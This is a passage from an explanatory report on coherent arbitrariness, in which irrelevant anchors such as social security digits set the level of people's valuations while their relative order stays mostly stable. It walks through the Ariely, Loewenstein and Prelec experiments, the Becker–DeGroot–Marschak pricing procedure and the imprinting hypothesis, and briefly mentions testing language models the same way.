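# Coherent Arbitrariness in Human Valuations and in Language Models

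## What it means for valuations to be arbitrary but orderly

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in how people price things. Something irrelevant, such as the last digits of an identity number, sets the overall level of their valuations, yet the valuations are still sensible relative to one another. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) named the pattern in *Coherent Arbitrariness* and illustrated it with an imagined student and two bottles of wine.

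Suppose a student is considering two bottles of wine, one average and one rare, and has no exact price in mind for either. She would pay somewhere between 5 and 30 dollars for the average wine and between 10 and 50 for the rare one. Her US social security number ends in 25, so an experimenter asks whether she would buy the average bottle for 25 dollars. For whatever reason, she says yes. This largely fixes her next answers. If the average wine is worth 25 dollars to her, the rare wine must be worth more, so when she names the most she would pay for each, both prices are above 25 dollars and the price for the rare wine is higher.

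If her number had ended in 12 and she had turned the average bottle down at 12 dollars, she would have priced it under 12, less than half her earlier price, though the bottle and her taste in wine were the same. She would still have priced the rare wine higher. Someone who saw only one of the two price lists would find nothing wrong with it. Orderly answers are normally evidence that a person is reporting a settled preference. Here the order is genuine, but a number unrelated to wine determined how high the prices were.

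### Levels, structure and anchors

Researchers measure such valuations in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give for a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good or to bear something unpleasant, such as a loud noise. The two can differ for the same object. *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* (Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, 2012) cites fieldwork in Uganda in which people were less willing to sell a bednet they had got for free than to buy one at the same price.

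The level of a set of valuations is how high they are overall. If one person prices a group of goods around 15 dollars and another prices the same goods around 50, their valuations differ in level. Structure is how the valuations relate to one another, in order or in ratio. An arbitrary level shows up in a between-subjects comparison, which looks at different people under different conditions, such as students with low digits and students with high ones. The comparison has to be between students because each has only one social security number and writes only one list. Orderliness shows up most clearly in a within-subject comparison, which looks at one person's answers across conditions, such as her prices for both wines.

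Some of the order in people's prices also seems to come from comparing the alternatives directly. Ariely and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Frederick and Fischhoff asked people how much they would pay for small and large quantities of toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. The larger quantity got higher offers both when different people priced each quantity and when the same person priced both, but the difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both.

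An anchor is an irrelevant number that a person considers before making a judgment. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, describe the usual procedure, in which the subject first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor and then gives her own figure. They want the anchor to be clearly uninformative, because following an informative number could be rational. Subjects may also assume that the experimenter mentioned the number for a reason. If they use it out of cooperation, researchers learn little about judgment from their answers. Researchers therefore take anchors from odd sources. One study based them on people's own phone numbers and then asked for the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe.

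### From a wheel of fortune to prices

The most famous of these sources is a wheel of fortune. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun one in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Chapman and Johnson report that warning people about the effect doesn't reduce it either, and that most subjects in one study denied any influence even though their answers showed it. They trace the idea to slightly earlier research by Slovic and Lichtenstein, in which people pricing a gamble seemed to start from the money at stake and adjust from there.

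Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the gap between two such groups into a standard measure, the anchoring index:

> anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if answers move one for one with it. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. To make different questions comparable, Jacowitz and Kahneman collected estimates from a separate calibration group and placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Their mean index was 0.49.

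Later values of the index vary widely. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, asked for the number of African countries in the United Nations. The mean estimate was 26.36 after an anchor of 12 and 48.22 after an anchor of 65, which gives an index of 0.41 when calculated with means instead of medians. The same people guessed the height of the tallest redwood after anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet, and the index was 0.74. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) found a mean index of 0.61 among players of a mobile prediction game, but its anchors were true and partly useful facts, such as a flight's shortest and longest recent times. Relying on them was not necessarily a mistake, so 0.61 probably overstates the effect of irrelevant numbers.

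These are all judgments of fact. The United Nations has a definite number of African members, and someone who doesn't know it has to guess. It is less obvious that an anchor should move a valuation, since each person is the only authority on what a thing is worth to her. Ariely and colleagues credit Johnson and Schkade's *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) with the first experimental demonstration that anchors move valuations. Johnson and Schkade asked subjects whether their certainty equivalent for a gamble, the sure sum they would find exactly as good as playing it, was above or below an anchor. The question influenced the sums the subjects then stated. Other researchers later found the same effect on willingness to pay for public goods. The 2003 experiments extended the method to ordinary shop goods and unpleasant sounds, and also tracked whether each person's valuations stayed in order.

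### Why the stated price should be an honest one

These results might only show that people name prices carelessly when their answers have no consequences, or strategically when they do. A buyer who thinks her answer will affect the price has a reason to name a low one. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is the simplest remedy, but it yields little information. As Berry and colleagues point out, someone who buys at 2 dollars may have been willing to pay 2.01 or 20.

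The usual solution comes from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964). The buyer states the most she would pay, and a random device then draws a price. If the drawn price is no higher than her stated one, she gets the good and pays the drawn price. Otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing. For WTA, the subject states the least she would take, and if the drawn price is higher, she bears the noise and receives the drawn price.

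In an invented example, a bottle is worth 30 dollars to the buyer, and the drawn price is equally likely to be 15, 25, 35 or 45 dollars. If she buys the bottle, her gain is 30 dollars minus what she pays.

| She states | Gain if 15 | Gain if 25 | Gain if 35 | Gain if 45 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 30 (the truth) | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 15 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 3.75 |

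Suppose a bottle is worth 30 to a buyer. If she states 20 and the price comes up as 25, she misses a bottle she would have been glad to buy. If she states 40 and the price comes up as 35, she pays more than the bottle is worth to her. Her statement determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price, so she can't get a lower price by understating her value. Whatever price comes up, she can't do better than to state her true value.

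Berry and colleagues recount that Goethe tried something similar in 1797. He sealed a secret price for his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* in an envelope and invited a publisher to bid against it. His lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher only had to match it, and Goethe never learned the most the publisher would have paid.

The proof that answering truthfully is best under this procedure assumes that people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, as expected utility theory prescribes, and not everybody does. People's bids also depend on which prices the device might draw. Berry and colleagues cite an experiment on a gift certificate for cookies in which valuations moved toward the middle of the possible prices, and *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* reports a growing body of such findings. The range of possible prices can thus act much like an anchor. An experimenter can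 keep this from biasing comparisons between groups by giving every group the same range, as Ariely and colleagues did in their first experiment with sounds.

Another limit, whatever range is chosen, is that the procedure removes people's reasons for misreporting a maximum but cannot give a maximum to someone who has none. The student who would pay "somewhere between 5 and 30 dollars" could say 9 or 26 and be equally sincere.

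### Same order, same ratio

Valuations can be orderly in a weak sense or a fairly demanding one. In the weak sense, the order of a person's prices stays the same, so if she prices A above B under one anchor, she does so under every anchor. In the demanding sense, the ratio between prices also stays the same, so if she prices A at about twice B under one anchor, she does so under every anchor. The invented figures below show what an anchor might do to the prices of three goods.

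| | Average wine | Chocolates | Rare wine | Mean price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| High anchor, every price tripled | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| High anchor, 20 dollars added to every price | 30 | 35 | 40 | 35 |

In the second row, the level has tripled but the structure is the same in both senses. The rare wine still costs the most, and it still costs exactly twice as much as the average one. In the third row, the order is the same but the ratio is not, since the rare wine now costs only a third more than the average one. An anchor preserves all the ratios in a set only if it multiplies every price by the same factor. That also preserves the order, but so does any other change that leaves higher prices higher.

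A stable order between two goods is weak evidence of a person's tastes if the labels already show which is better. Someone with no interest in wine would still price a rare wine above an average one. A stable order between wine and chocolates would be more informative, because the descriptions don't show which is better and the person has to rely on her own tastes. A stable ratio is more informative still, because she has to keep track of how much better one thing is than another. The 2003 experiments found a stable order within pairs of similar goods, and stable ratios for sounds of different lengths.

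### What consumer theory leads one to expect

In standard consumer theory, a shopper's preferences are set before she enters the shop. She can rank any two bundles of goods, and her rankings are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Her income and the prices determine what she can afford, and she picks the bundle she ranks highest. Her WTP for a bottle therefore depends on her preferences, her income and the prices, and not on her social security number. If the theory is right, the anchor should not change either the structure or the level of her valuations.

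Economists rarely test the level of people's valuations, because they cannot observe what a good is worth to someone. Instead, they test responses to change, such as whether people buy less of something when its price goes up. Ariely and colleagues cite Gary Becker (not the Becker behind the pricing procedure above), who showed in 1962 that consumers who picked at random from the bundles they could afford would also, on the whole, buy less of a good as it became more expensive. This happens because they could no longer afford many of the bundles that contain a lot of it. A sensible response to price is therefore not enough to show that people have settled preferences.

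Some economists treat a preference ordering as only a convenient summary of consistent choices, which need not describe anything in the shopper's head. The student with the two wines does well by that standard, because each price list she might have written is consistent. The conflict is between the list she wrote and the one she would have written if her digits had been different. Whether that conflict counts against her having a preference depends on what one means by a preference.

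The psychological question is what explains the human pattern. A first, partly arbitrary answer may create a value that later answers then follow. Preferences may instead be mostly stable, and anchors weaker than the early experiments suggested. Or people may know quite well how much they like or dislike something, and have trouble only when they must express it in dollars.

The other question is philosophical. If the level of the prices turns out to be arbitrary and their structure orderly, is the structure enough to justify saying that the student, or a language model, prefers one wine to the other? Preferences, like beliefs and desires, are attitudes, which are mental states directed at something. Attributing an attitude means saying, with justification, that someone or something has it. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, will also name a price for a bottle of wine.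 A model answers on the basis of its context, the text it has before it at that moment. Unlike with a student, an experimenter can therefore put the same question to the same model with a different anchor, in a fresh context that holds none of its earlier answers, and compare the two price lists.

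## The experiments with social security numbers and unpleasant sounds

Ariely and colleagues ran their first experiment on 55 MBA students at MIT, during the first meeting of a market research course. They showed the class six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. They described each product briefly without mentioning its market price. The average price of the products was about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then wrote down the most they would pay. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) reproduces the answer form, which had the second question directly below the first, so students could see the anchor price when they answered.

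The students' answers could lead to real purchases. A random device determined whether a student's yes-or-no answer or her stated price would count, and if the price counted, the Becker procedure determined whether she bought the product. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis add in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* that Prelec had explained the procedure in class beforehand, and that only six students, one per product, had to act on their answers. Any one student's price for any one product therefore had at most a 1 in 55 chance of mattering. Stating an honest price was still the best strategy, but students had little reason to think hard about it.

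### Prices that tripled

Ariely and colleagues sorted the students by their digits into five groups of 11. The table shows the average price in dollars that each group put on five of the products. The two ratio columns were calculated for this report by dividing the paper's averages.

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Keyboard ÷ trackball | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare ÷ average | Chocolates |
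|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 8.64 | 16.09 | 1.86 | 8.64 | 11.73 | 1.36 | 9.55 |
| Second | 11.82 | 26.82 | 2.27 | 14.45 | 22.45 | 1.55 | 10.64 |
| Middle | 13.45 | 29.27 | 2.18 | 12.55 | 18.09 | 1.44 | 12.45 |
| Fourth | 21.18 | 34.55 | 1.63 | 15.45 | 24.55 | 1.59 | 13.27 |
| Highest fifth | 26.18 | 55.64 | 2.13 | 27.91 | 37.55 | 1.35 | 20.64 |

Students with the highest digits offered at least three times as much as students with the lowest for the wines and computer accessories, and a little over twice as much for the book and the chocolates. The correlation between digits and price, which would be 0 if the digits made no difference and 1 if prices rose with them in a straight line, ranged from about 0.32 for the book to 0.52 for the keyboard. Squaring the correlations shows that the digits account for 10 to 27 percent of the variation in price between students. That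 is a lot for a number that should account for none of it, though most of the variation had other sources. All six correlations come from the same 55 students and the same digits, so they are not independent confirmations. A student who was willing to pay a lot for everything and happened to have high digits would have raised all six.

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reports that, averaged over all six products, students with digits from 00 to 49 offered 14.24 dollars and students with digits from 50 to 99 offered 25.02 dollars, or 76 percent more. If the digits were evenly spread, the average anchors in the two halves were about 25 and 75 dollars, which makes the anchoring index roughly 0.22. That is less than half of what Jacowitz and Kahneman found for guesses about facts. One likely reason is that many of the anchors were far above what these students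 would consider paying. Even in the highest fifth of digits, only the keyboard averaged more than 40 dollars.

### Ratios that hardly moved

Within the two pairs of similar products, relative prices were far steadier than absolute prices. The keyboard's average price stayed between 1.6 and 2.3 times the trackball's, and the rare wine's stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 times the average wine's. Neither ratio rose or fell steadily as the social security digits increased.

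Within a pair, the digits worked more like a multiplier than like a surcharge. The trackball's price rose by 17.54 dollars from the lowest fifth to the highest. If high digits had added the same amount to the keyboard's price, the keyboard would have been only 1.3 times as expensive as the trackball in the highest fifth, but it was 2.1 times as expensive.

The pattern is looser across categories, where even the order of the group averages changes. In the lowest fifth, the chocolates averaged 9.55 dollars and the trackball 8.64, but in the highest fifth the chocolates averaged 20.64 and the trackball 26.18. The order of the rare wine and the design book also reversed. The book averaged about a dollar more than the wine in the lowest fifth, and the wine averaged 7.55 dollars more than the book in the highest.

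Little can be concluded from these reversals. The 11 students in the lowest fifth offered a total of about 105 dollars for the chocolates and about 95 for the trackball, so a single student could have reversed the order by offering a little over 10 dollars more for the trackball. Each fifth also consists of different people, some of whom presumably like chocolate more than others. A reversal between group averages therefore doesn't show that any student would have ranked the goods differently with different digits.

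Ariely and colleagues report results for individuals only for the two easier comparisons. Over 95 percent of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) identify the wines as a 1998 Côtes du Rhône and a 1996 Hermitage, and say that the descriptions, which drew on a wine magazine, made it obvious to the students which was superior.

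### A noise with no market price

These results could still be compatible with settled preferences. The students may not have known what a cordless trackball was worth to them or what they could resell it for, and people who are unsure of a price may rely on whatever number is at hand. For the remaining experiments on prices, Ariely and colleagues therefore used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price to remember and which people can sample but not resell. People will put up with it for a few cents or a few dollars, so the sums are like those of everyday shopping. Earlier research had also found that people hardly become more or less sensitive to annoying sounds over time, so the experimenters could repeat the same experience many times.

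In Experiment 2, 132 people at MIT listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal. About half were undergraduates, and the rest were MBA students and a few recruiters from investment banks. Before the sound began, one group read on a screen that they would have to say whether they would hear it again for 10 cents. A second group read the same text with 50 cents, and a third group saw no such price. Ariely and colleagues ran a separate study to check whether seeing the price first affected how people experienced the sound, and found that the order made no difference.

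Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Over nine trials, they went through the three durations three times, either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest. After each answer, participants indicated on the computer whether they would accept 5 cents less and whether they would accept 5 cents more. If they did not answer no to the first and yes to the second, the computer prompted them to reconsider. The Becker procedure then settled the trial with a random price between 5 cents and 1 dollar.

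The high-anchor group asked for 59.60 cents on average and the low-anchor group for 39.82. With means in place of medians, this gives

> anchoring index = (59.60 − 39.82) ÷ (50 − 10) = 0.49

which happens to match the average that Jacowitz and Kahneman found for questions of fact. These subjects had just heard the thing they were pricing. It seems to have protected them no better than people who guess at a fact they have never looked up.

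The group without an anchor asked for 43.87 cents, significantly less than the high-anchor group but not significantly more than the low-anchor group. So most of the difference between the two anchor groups comes from the high anchor raising prices. But 43.87 cents can't be taken as the price people had in mind before seeing any numbers, because this group also saw a display of the possible random prices, in which low prices were more common than high ones.

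The high anchor also reduced people's earnings. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for more, so the random price exceeded theirs less often. They heard 2.8 of the nine sounds on average and earned 1.53 dollars, while the low-anchor group heard 4.5 and earned 2.16 dollars. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups probably disliked the noise about equally at the start. So either the high-anchor group asked for more than their real minimum and turned down money they would have been glad to take, or the low-anchor group accepted too little to make up for the noise.

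### Longer sounds and repeated trials

People wanted more money for longer sounds. Averaged over all groups, they wanted 28.35 cents for 10 seconds, 48.69 for 30 seconds and 66.25 for 60 seconds. Ariely and colleagues call the relationship almost linear. The price did rise by similar amounts from one duration to the next, about 20 cents and then 18, but it did not rise in proportion to the seconds, since people wanted only 2.3 times as much for a sound six times as long.

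They also calculated the ratios between each person's prices for the different durations. The average ratios did not differ significantly between the three anchor groups. This is the paper's best evidence that valuations can be coherent in the demanding sense, and it is better than the ratios from the first experiment because it comes from individuals. People can easily tell that 60 seconds of screaming is worse than 10, but the screen did not show how much worse in money. Groups whose overall prices differed by half still gave similar ratios on average. However, finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that the ratios are equal, and each group had only about 44 people.

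The nine trials tested whether the anchor's effect would fade with experience, and it did not. Prices fell between the first and second run through the durations, but the gap between the groups did not narrow significantly. Comparing only the first trial with the last gave the same result, as did comparing each person's trend over the nine trials.

This answers the objection that people need only a little practice with a good before they can price it, but these subjects may not have had any useful feedback to learn from. When a subject hears the scream again, she learns only how unpleasant it is, which she already knew. She can't learn from the random price how much money would make up for hearing it. If she asks for too much, she sits in silence for a moment and goes on to the next trial. A shopper who overpays for something every week and notices at the end of the month gets more useful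 feedback.

Nobody can recheck these figures because the data from Experiment 2 are lost. Maniadis and colleagues learned this when they prepared a rerun, which found a smaller difference. They also argue that Experiment 2's main statistical test must contain a mistake, because it has 126 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people minus the number of groups) but compares two groups with only about 88 people in total. This objection looks wrong, because researchers often estimate random variation from everyone in an experiment even when they compare just two of its groups. The experiment had 132 people in six groups (three anchors with two orders each), and 132 minus 6 is 126.

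### A number of one's own and ten times the money

Experiment 2 left two objections open. The first is that the anchor of 10 or 50 cents came from the experimenter, so subjects might have thought it told them something about the noise. Ariely and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that the noise poses a small risk to her hearing and takes the anchor as a hint about the size of that risk. The second objection is that people do not try very hard when only a few dimes are at stake.

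In Experiment 3, 90 MIT students each converted three digits of their social security number into a dollar amount, so that 678 became $6.78, and said whether they would listen to the sound again for that amount. The sounds lasted 100, 300 and 600 seconds, ten times as long as before, and the possible random prices were also ten times as high. Each student named a price for each duration once.

Students whose digits were below the median asked for 3.55 dollars on average, and those with digits above it asked for 5.76, or 62 percent more. If the digits were evenly spread, the index is about 0.44. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds. The gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups in Experiment 2 was 50 percent, so there is no sign that larger sums made people more careful. The stakes were still modest. Ten dollars for ten minutes of noise would matter to most students, but the result does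 not show how people price large purchases such as a house.

People wanted 66 cents to hear 60 seconds of an unpleasant sound in Experiment 2, and about 2.90 dollars to hear 100 seconds in Experiment 3, averaged over the two orders in which the durations came. The price was thus more than four times as high for a sound less than twice as long, yet within either experiment, tripling the duration raised the price by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7. The order of the durations in Experiment 3 also affected the prices, which bears on the theory that a first answer fixes later ones.

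Part of this is mechanical, because no random price in Experiment 2 exceeded 1 dollar. Nobody had a reason to distinguish between asking for 1.50 dollars and 3 dollars, and Ariely and colleagues counted the 7.7 percent of answers above a dollar as 101 cents. But most answers were below the limit, and people were probably also influenced by the range of prices they saw, as the cookie buyers were in the experiment that Berry and colleagues cite. If so, the range set the overall level of the group's prices, while the anchor moved people up or down within that range.

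### How arbitrary the digits were

A student's own number is a better anchor than one chosen by the experimenter only if it is unrelated to her valuations. Published accounts differ on which digits the students used. The 2003 paper says they entered the first three digits of their social security numbers, but in 2005 Ariely and colleagues described what appears to be the same experiment and wrote that it was the last three.

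According to the Social Security Administration's *The SSN Numbering Scheme*, the first three digits were a geographical code, with the lowest numbers on the east coast and the highest on the west coast. The last four were a running serial number. If the students had entered the first three, the low-anchor group would have contained more people from the East and the high-anchor group more from the West, and any regional difference in what people expect to earn would have been mixed up with the effect of the anchor.

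The participants probably entered the last three digits of their social security numbers. Their entries went up to 997, but the Social Security Administration does not assign numbers that begin with 900 to 999. The average entry was 523, which is also close to the average that evenly distributed digits would give.

Even final digits are not strictly random. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the digits correlate with where and at what time of year a person was born, though Fudenberg and colleagues think this is unlikely to affect bids. People's beliefs about the digits are a more serious worry. The same paper cites experiments that Chapman and Johnson published in 1999. In one, a third of the participants said that an anchor from their social security number was informative. In another, 57 percent thought that the experimenter wanted the number to influence them.

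Using people's own digits therefore weakens the objection that the numbers conveyed information, but does not eliminate it. In the first experiment, at least, the researchers reminded students that the digits meant nothing. With the sounds, it is hard to say what the information could be, since someone who had just listened to a noise would have to believe that she could learn something more about it from her social security number. A wish to please the experimenter is easier to imagine, but under the Becker procedure, acting on that wish would risk losing money or hearing noise for too little pay.

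### An auction for noise

Economists also have reason to doubt that individual mistakes matter much, because markets may correct them. Ariely and colleagues mention an earlier study in which market trading roughly halved the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when predicting what less informed people will think. In Experiment 4, they replaced the Becker procedure with an auction.

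The 53 students, again from MIT, took part in eight groups of six to eight people. Everyone heard the 30-second scream and then considered whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for a given sum, which was 10 cents in some groups and 1 dollar in others. In each of nine trials, they wrote down the payment they wanted for a sound of a given length, and the experimenter put all the bids on a board. The three lowest bidders heard the sound, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. As in the Becker procedure, nobody had a reason to ask for more than their real minimum.

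The average bids, in cents, were as follows.

| Anchor | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds ÷ 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 24 | 38 | 67 | 2.8 |
| 1 dollar | 47 | 132 | 211 | 4.5 |

Averaged over the durations, bids were 43 cents under the low anchor and 130 cents under the high one, for an index of 0.97. An extra 10 cents in a purely hypothetical question went with bids almost 10 cents higher. The index is about twice that of Experiment 2, but not necessarily because of the auction. The high anchor also differed, at a dollar instead of 50 cents, and there was no range of random prices to discourage bids above a dollar.

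The anchor didn't change the order of the durations, but it did change the ratios between their average bids. The average bid for a 60-second sound was 2.8 times the bid for a 10-second one under the low anchor and 4.5 times under the high anchor. Going from the low anchor to the high one doubled the average bid for the shortest sound and more than tripled the other two. So the auction shows coherence in the weak sense, but its averages don't support coherence in the demanding sense.

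These averages may exaggerate the difference. The mean payment per sound was 8 cents under the low anchor and 59 cents under the high one, well below the mean bids. In a group of six to eight, the fourth-lowest bid is near the middle, so a few very high bids probably raised the means. The individual ratios from Experiment 2 are better evidence on whether anchors leave ratios unchanged, but the auction bids do not appear to fit that claim.

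The 53 students also provide less independent evidence than 53 separate cases would, because they were in eight groups and saw each other's bids after the first trial. The statistical test of the anchor's effect nevertheless treats them as separate. The gap is large enough that the anchor very likely had an effect, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The gap between the two anchor conditions did not close over the nine trials, in either the bids or the auction prices. Within seven of the eight groups, though, the bids moved closer together as the auction went on. The bidders presumably looked at the board and moved toward what others were asking, as bidders in an earlier auction for gambles had done. They had little reason to learn from other people's prices here, as they might elsewhere, because everyone had already heard the noise and everyone in the room had considered the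 same arbitrary sum. Groups that started from a dollar settled on higher prices than groups that started from 10 cents, and no group saw another group's board.

That makes the experiment good evidence against the idea that competition alone leads people to the right price. It is weaker evidence about ordinary markets, where people who have seen different numbers trade with one another. If Ariely and colleagues had put both kinds of bidder in the same room, those who had considered 10 cents would have made most of the low bids and heard most of the sounds, and the price would have dropped toward their bids. The market would then have had a single price, but that price would still have depended on how many people in the room had seen the low anchor.

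## The view that a first answer creates the value and later answers follow it

Ariely and colleagues explain both the arbitrary level and the orderly structure of people's valuations with one process, which they call imprinting. People come to an unfamiliar pricing task without a definite price in mind, so irrelevant things can easily sway their first answer. They then remember that answer and try to keep later ones consistent with it.

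Imprinting would also explain why the anchor's effect did not fade over nine trials with the same noise. If people's first answer became their price, they had no other price to discover through practice. Had the anchor only distracted them from a true price they already had in mind, their answers should have moved closer to that price with practice.

### How a range turns into a price

The process starts from a range of acceptable prices, such as the wine student's 5 to 30 dollars for the average bottle and 10 to 50 for the rare one. She would buy the average wine at 3 dollars and refuse it at 40. At 25 dollars she might do either, but the experimenter asks for a yes or a no, so she gives one. Ariely and colleagues admit that they know little about how people choose in such a case. They only assume that she remembers the choice and uses it as a precedent.

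Suppose she says yes. The range for the average wine then shrinks from 5–30 dollars to 25–30. The range for the rare wine also shrinks, from 10–50 to 25–50, although nobody has asked her about it, because it has to be worth more than the average wine. If she says no, the range for the average wine shrinks only to 5–25, and the rare wine could still be worth almost anything between 10 and 50 dollars, as long as it is worth more than the average one.

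These steps raise average prices only if the first answer is fairly haphazard. The invented figures below assume that the student names the middle of her remaining range for the average wine. Four-fifths of her original range lies above 10 dollars, so one might expect her to say yes four times out of five at that price, and only one time in five at 25 dollars. The fourth column uses those chances, and the last column assumes that she is equally likely to say yes or no at either price.

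| Price in the first question | She names after a yes | She names after a no | Average if her answers follow the range | Average if yes and no are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.00 | 7.50 | 17.50 | 13.75 |
| 25 | 27.50 | 15.00 | 17.50 | 21.25 |

If her answers follow her range, the higher anchor raises the price she names after either answer but makes a yes less likely, and the two effects cancel out. If she is equally likely to say yes at either price, the average price she names rises by 7.50 dollars. So imprinting requires people to be much less sensitive to the first price than their ranges would suggest. There is some evidence that they are. In Experiment 5, 55 percent of the students who considered hearing a noise again for 10 cents said yes, compared with 73 percent of those who considered 90 cents, a difference that chance could easily produce in so small a group.

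A shrinking range can't explain all of the anchoring, though. Someone whose range for the average wine ends at 30 dollars will turn it down at both 50 and 90 dollars, and neither refusal will narrow her range. Yet in the first experiment, the students in the highest fifth of digits offered more than twice as much for that wine as those in the middle fifth. If the digits were evenly spread, the highest fifth had considered prices of about 80 to 99 dollars, which few of them can have found acceptable. Ariely and colleagues deliberately leave the cause of anchoring open. They assume that an irrelevant number can move a first answer, and their hypothesis is mainly about what happens afterwards.

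### The same sound, first or last

In Experiment 3, some students priced the long sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest, which allows a test of how the first price affects later ones. If people have little idea what a sound is worth, their first price should be close to the anchor whether the sound lasts 100 seconds or 600. Students who started with the shortest sound should then ask for more as the sounds get longer, while those who started with the longest should ask for less as the sounds get shorter. The two groups' prices should therefore diverge, and they did. The table gives the average payment each group asked for, in dollars.

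| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds | 600 ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 3.78 | 5.56 | 7.15 | 1.9 |
| Longest first | 2.01 | 3.65 | 5.16 | 2.6 |
| First answers only | 3.78 | – | 5.16 | 1.4 |

Students who heard the 600-second sound last asked for $7.15 to hear it, while those who heard it first asked for $5.16. The difference was larger for the 100-second sound, for which students asked $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. Students who started with the shortest sound asked for more to hear 300 seconds of the noise than students who started with the longest asked for 600 seconds.

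The last row compares only first answers, which come from different people. They valued a sound six times as long at only 1.4 times as much, while within each group the values of the same two sounds differed by a factor of 1.9 or 2.6. The gap between first answers was $1.38, and the gaps within the groups were $3.37 and $3.15. So somewhat less than half of the gap within each group was present before anyone had an earlier price to compare with, and the rest appeared only when the same person priced one sound after another.

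Even the 1.4 may partly result from comparison. Every student had considered a payment for 300 seconds of the noise before naming any price, so those who began with 600 seconds already knew it was longer than that, and those who began with 100 knew it was shorter.

The later prices also suggest that people move from one answer to the next by a roughly constant amount. From each sound to the next, the average price rose or fell by between 1.51 and 1.78 dollars, whether the duration changed by a factor of three or of two. Roughly equal steps keep the prices ranked by duration but do not preserve their ratios, which is why the ratios differed between the two orders in which people priced the sounds. The stable ratios in Experiment 2 are consistent with this because they came from comparing anchor groups, each of which included people from both orders.

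Another explanation is that students compared durations rather than remembered prices. Five minutes of noise may seem long to someone who has just thought about 100 seconds, and short to someone who has just thought about ten minutes. Each student's earlier price was paired with an earlier duration, so Experiment 3 can't show which of the two she used for comparison.

### Three anchors in opposite orders

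Ariely and colleagues designed Experiment 5 to test imprinting more directly. They asked 44 MIT students to price three 30-second sounds: a constant high-pitched sound, a fluctuating one and white noise. The sounds were about equally unpleasant. Before pricing each one, students said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for a certain amount. The amounts rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other. The prices they then stated counted for real money under the Becker procedure.

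| | First sound | Second sound | Third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising anchors | 33.5 (after 10) | 43.5 (after 50) | 45.3 (after 90) |
| Falling anchors | 72.8 (after 90) | 63.2 (after 50) | 63.1 (after 10) |

On the third sound, the students who had started with an anchor of 90 cents and had just considered 10 cents still asked for 63.1 cents on average. Those who had started at 10 cents and had just considered 90 asked for 45.3 cents.

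This is hard to explain if the students took the anchors as information. By the third sound, both groups had considered the same three amounts (10, 50 and 90 cents) in different orders. Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence arrives in, so the two groups should have asked for the same payment. If the students instead took each amount as a hint about the particular sound it came with, the latest amount should have counted most, and the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more than the other group, but it asked for less.

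Still, the first answer didn't completely fix the later ones. The gap between the groups fell from 39 cents on the first sound to 20 on the second, when both had just considered 50 cents. It fell only to 18 on the third, although each group had just considered an amount at the opposite extreme from its first. This small drop is what one would expect if anchors affect people less once they have their own earlier prices to go by. Answers to the hypothetical questions also fit this explanation. On the third sound, 41 percent said yes to 10 cents and 82 percent to 90 cents, a much wider difference than on the first. But the groups were small, and if the students were split evenly, the difference grew from four people to nine.

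The term "imprinting" may also overstate what happened. In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) replicated an effect in which one numerical estimate influences the next on the same scale. People's earlier guesses can thus influence their later ones even when a guess clearly doesn't create the value. *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025) also found that the first of two anchors had more influence on numerical judgments, but this advantage was no longer significant when people did a distracting task after each anchor. If prices behave like these judgments, a brief interruption might have weakened the carryover in Experiment 5, whereas a value created by the first answer should outlast such an interruption.

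### How long a first answer lasts

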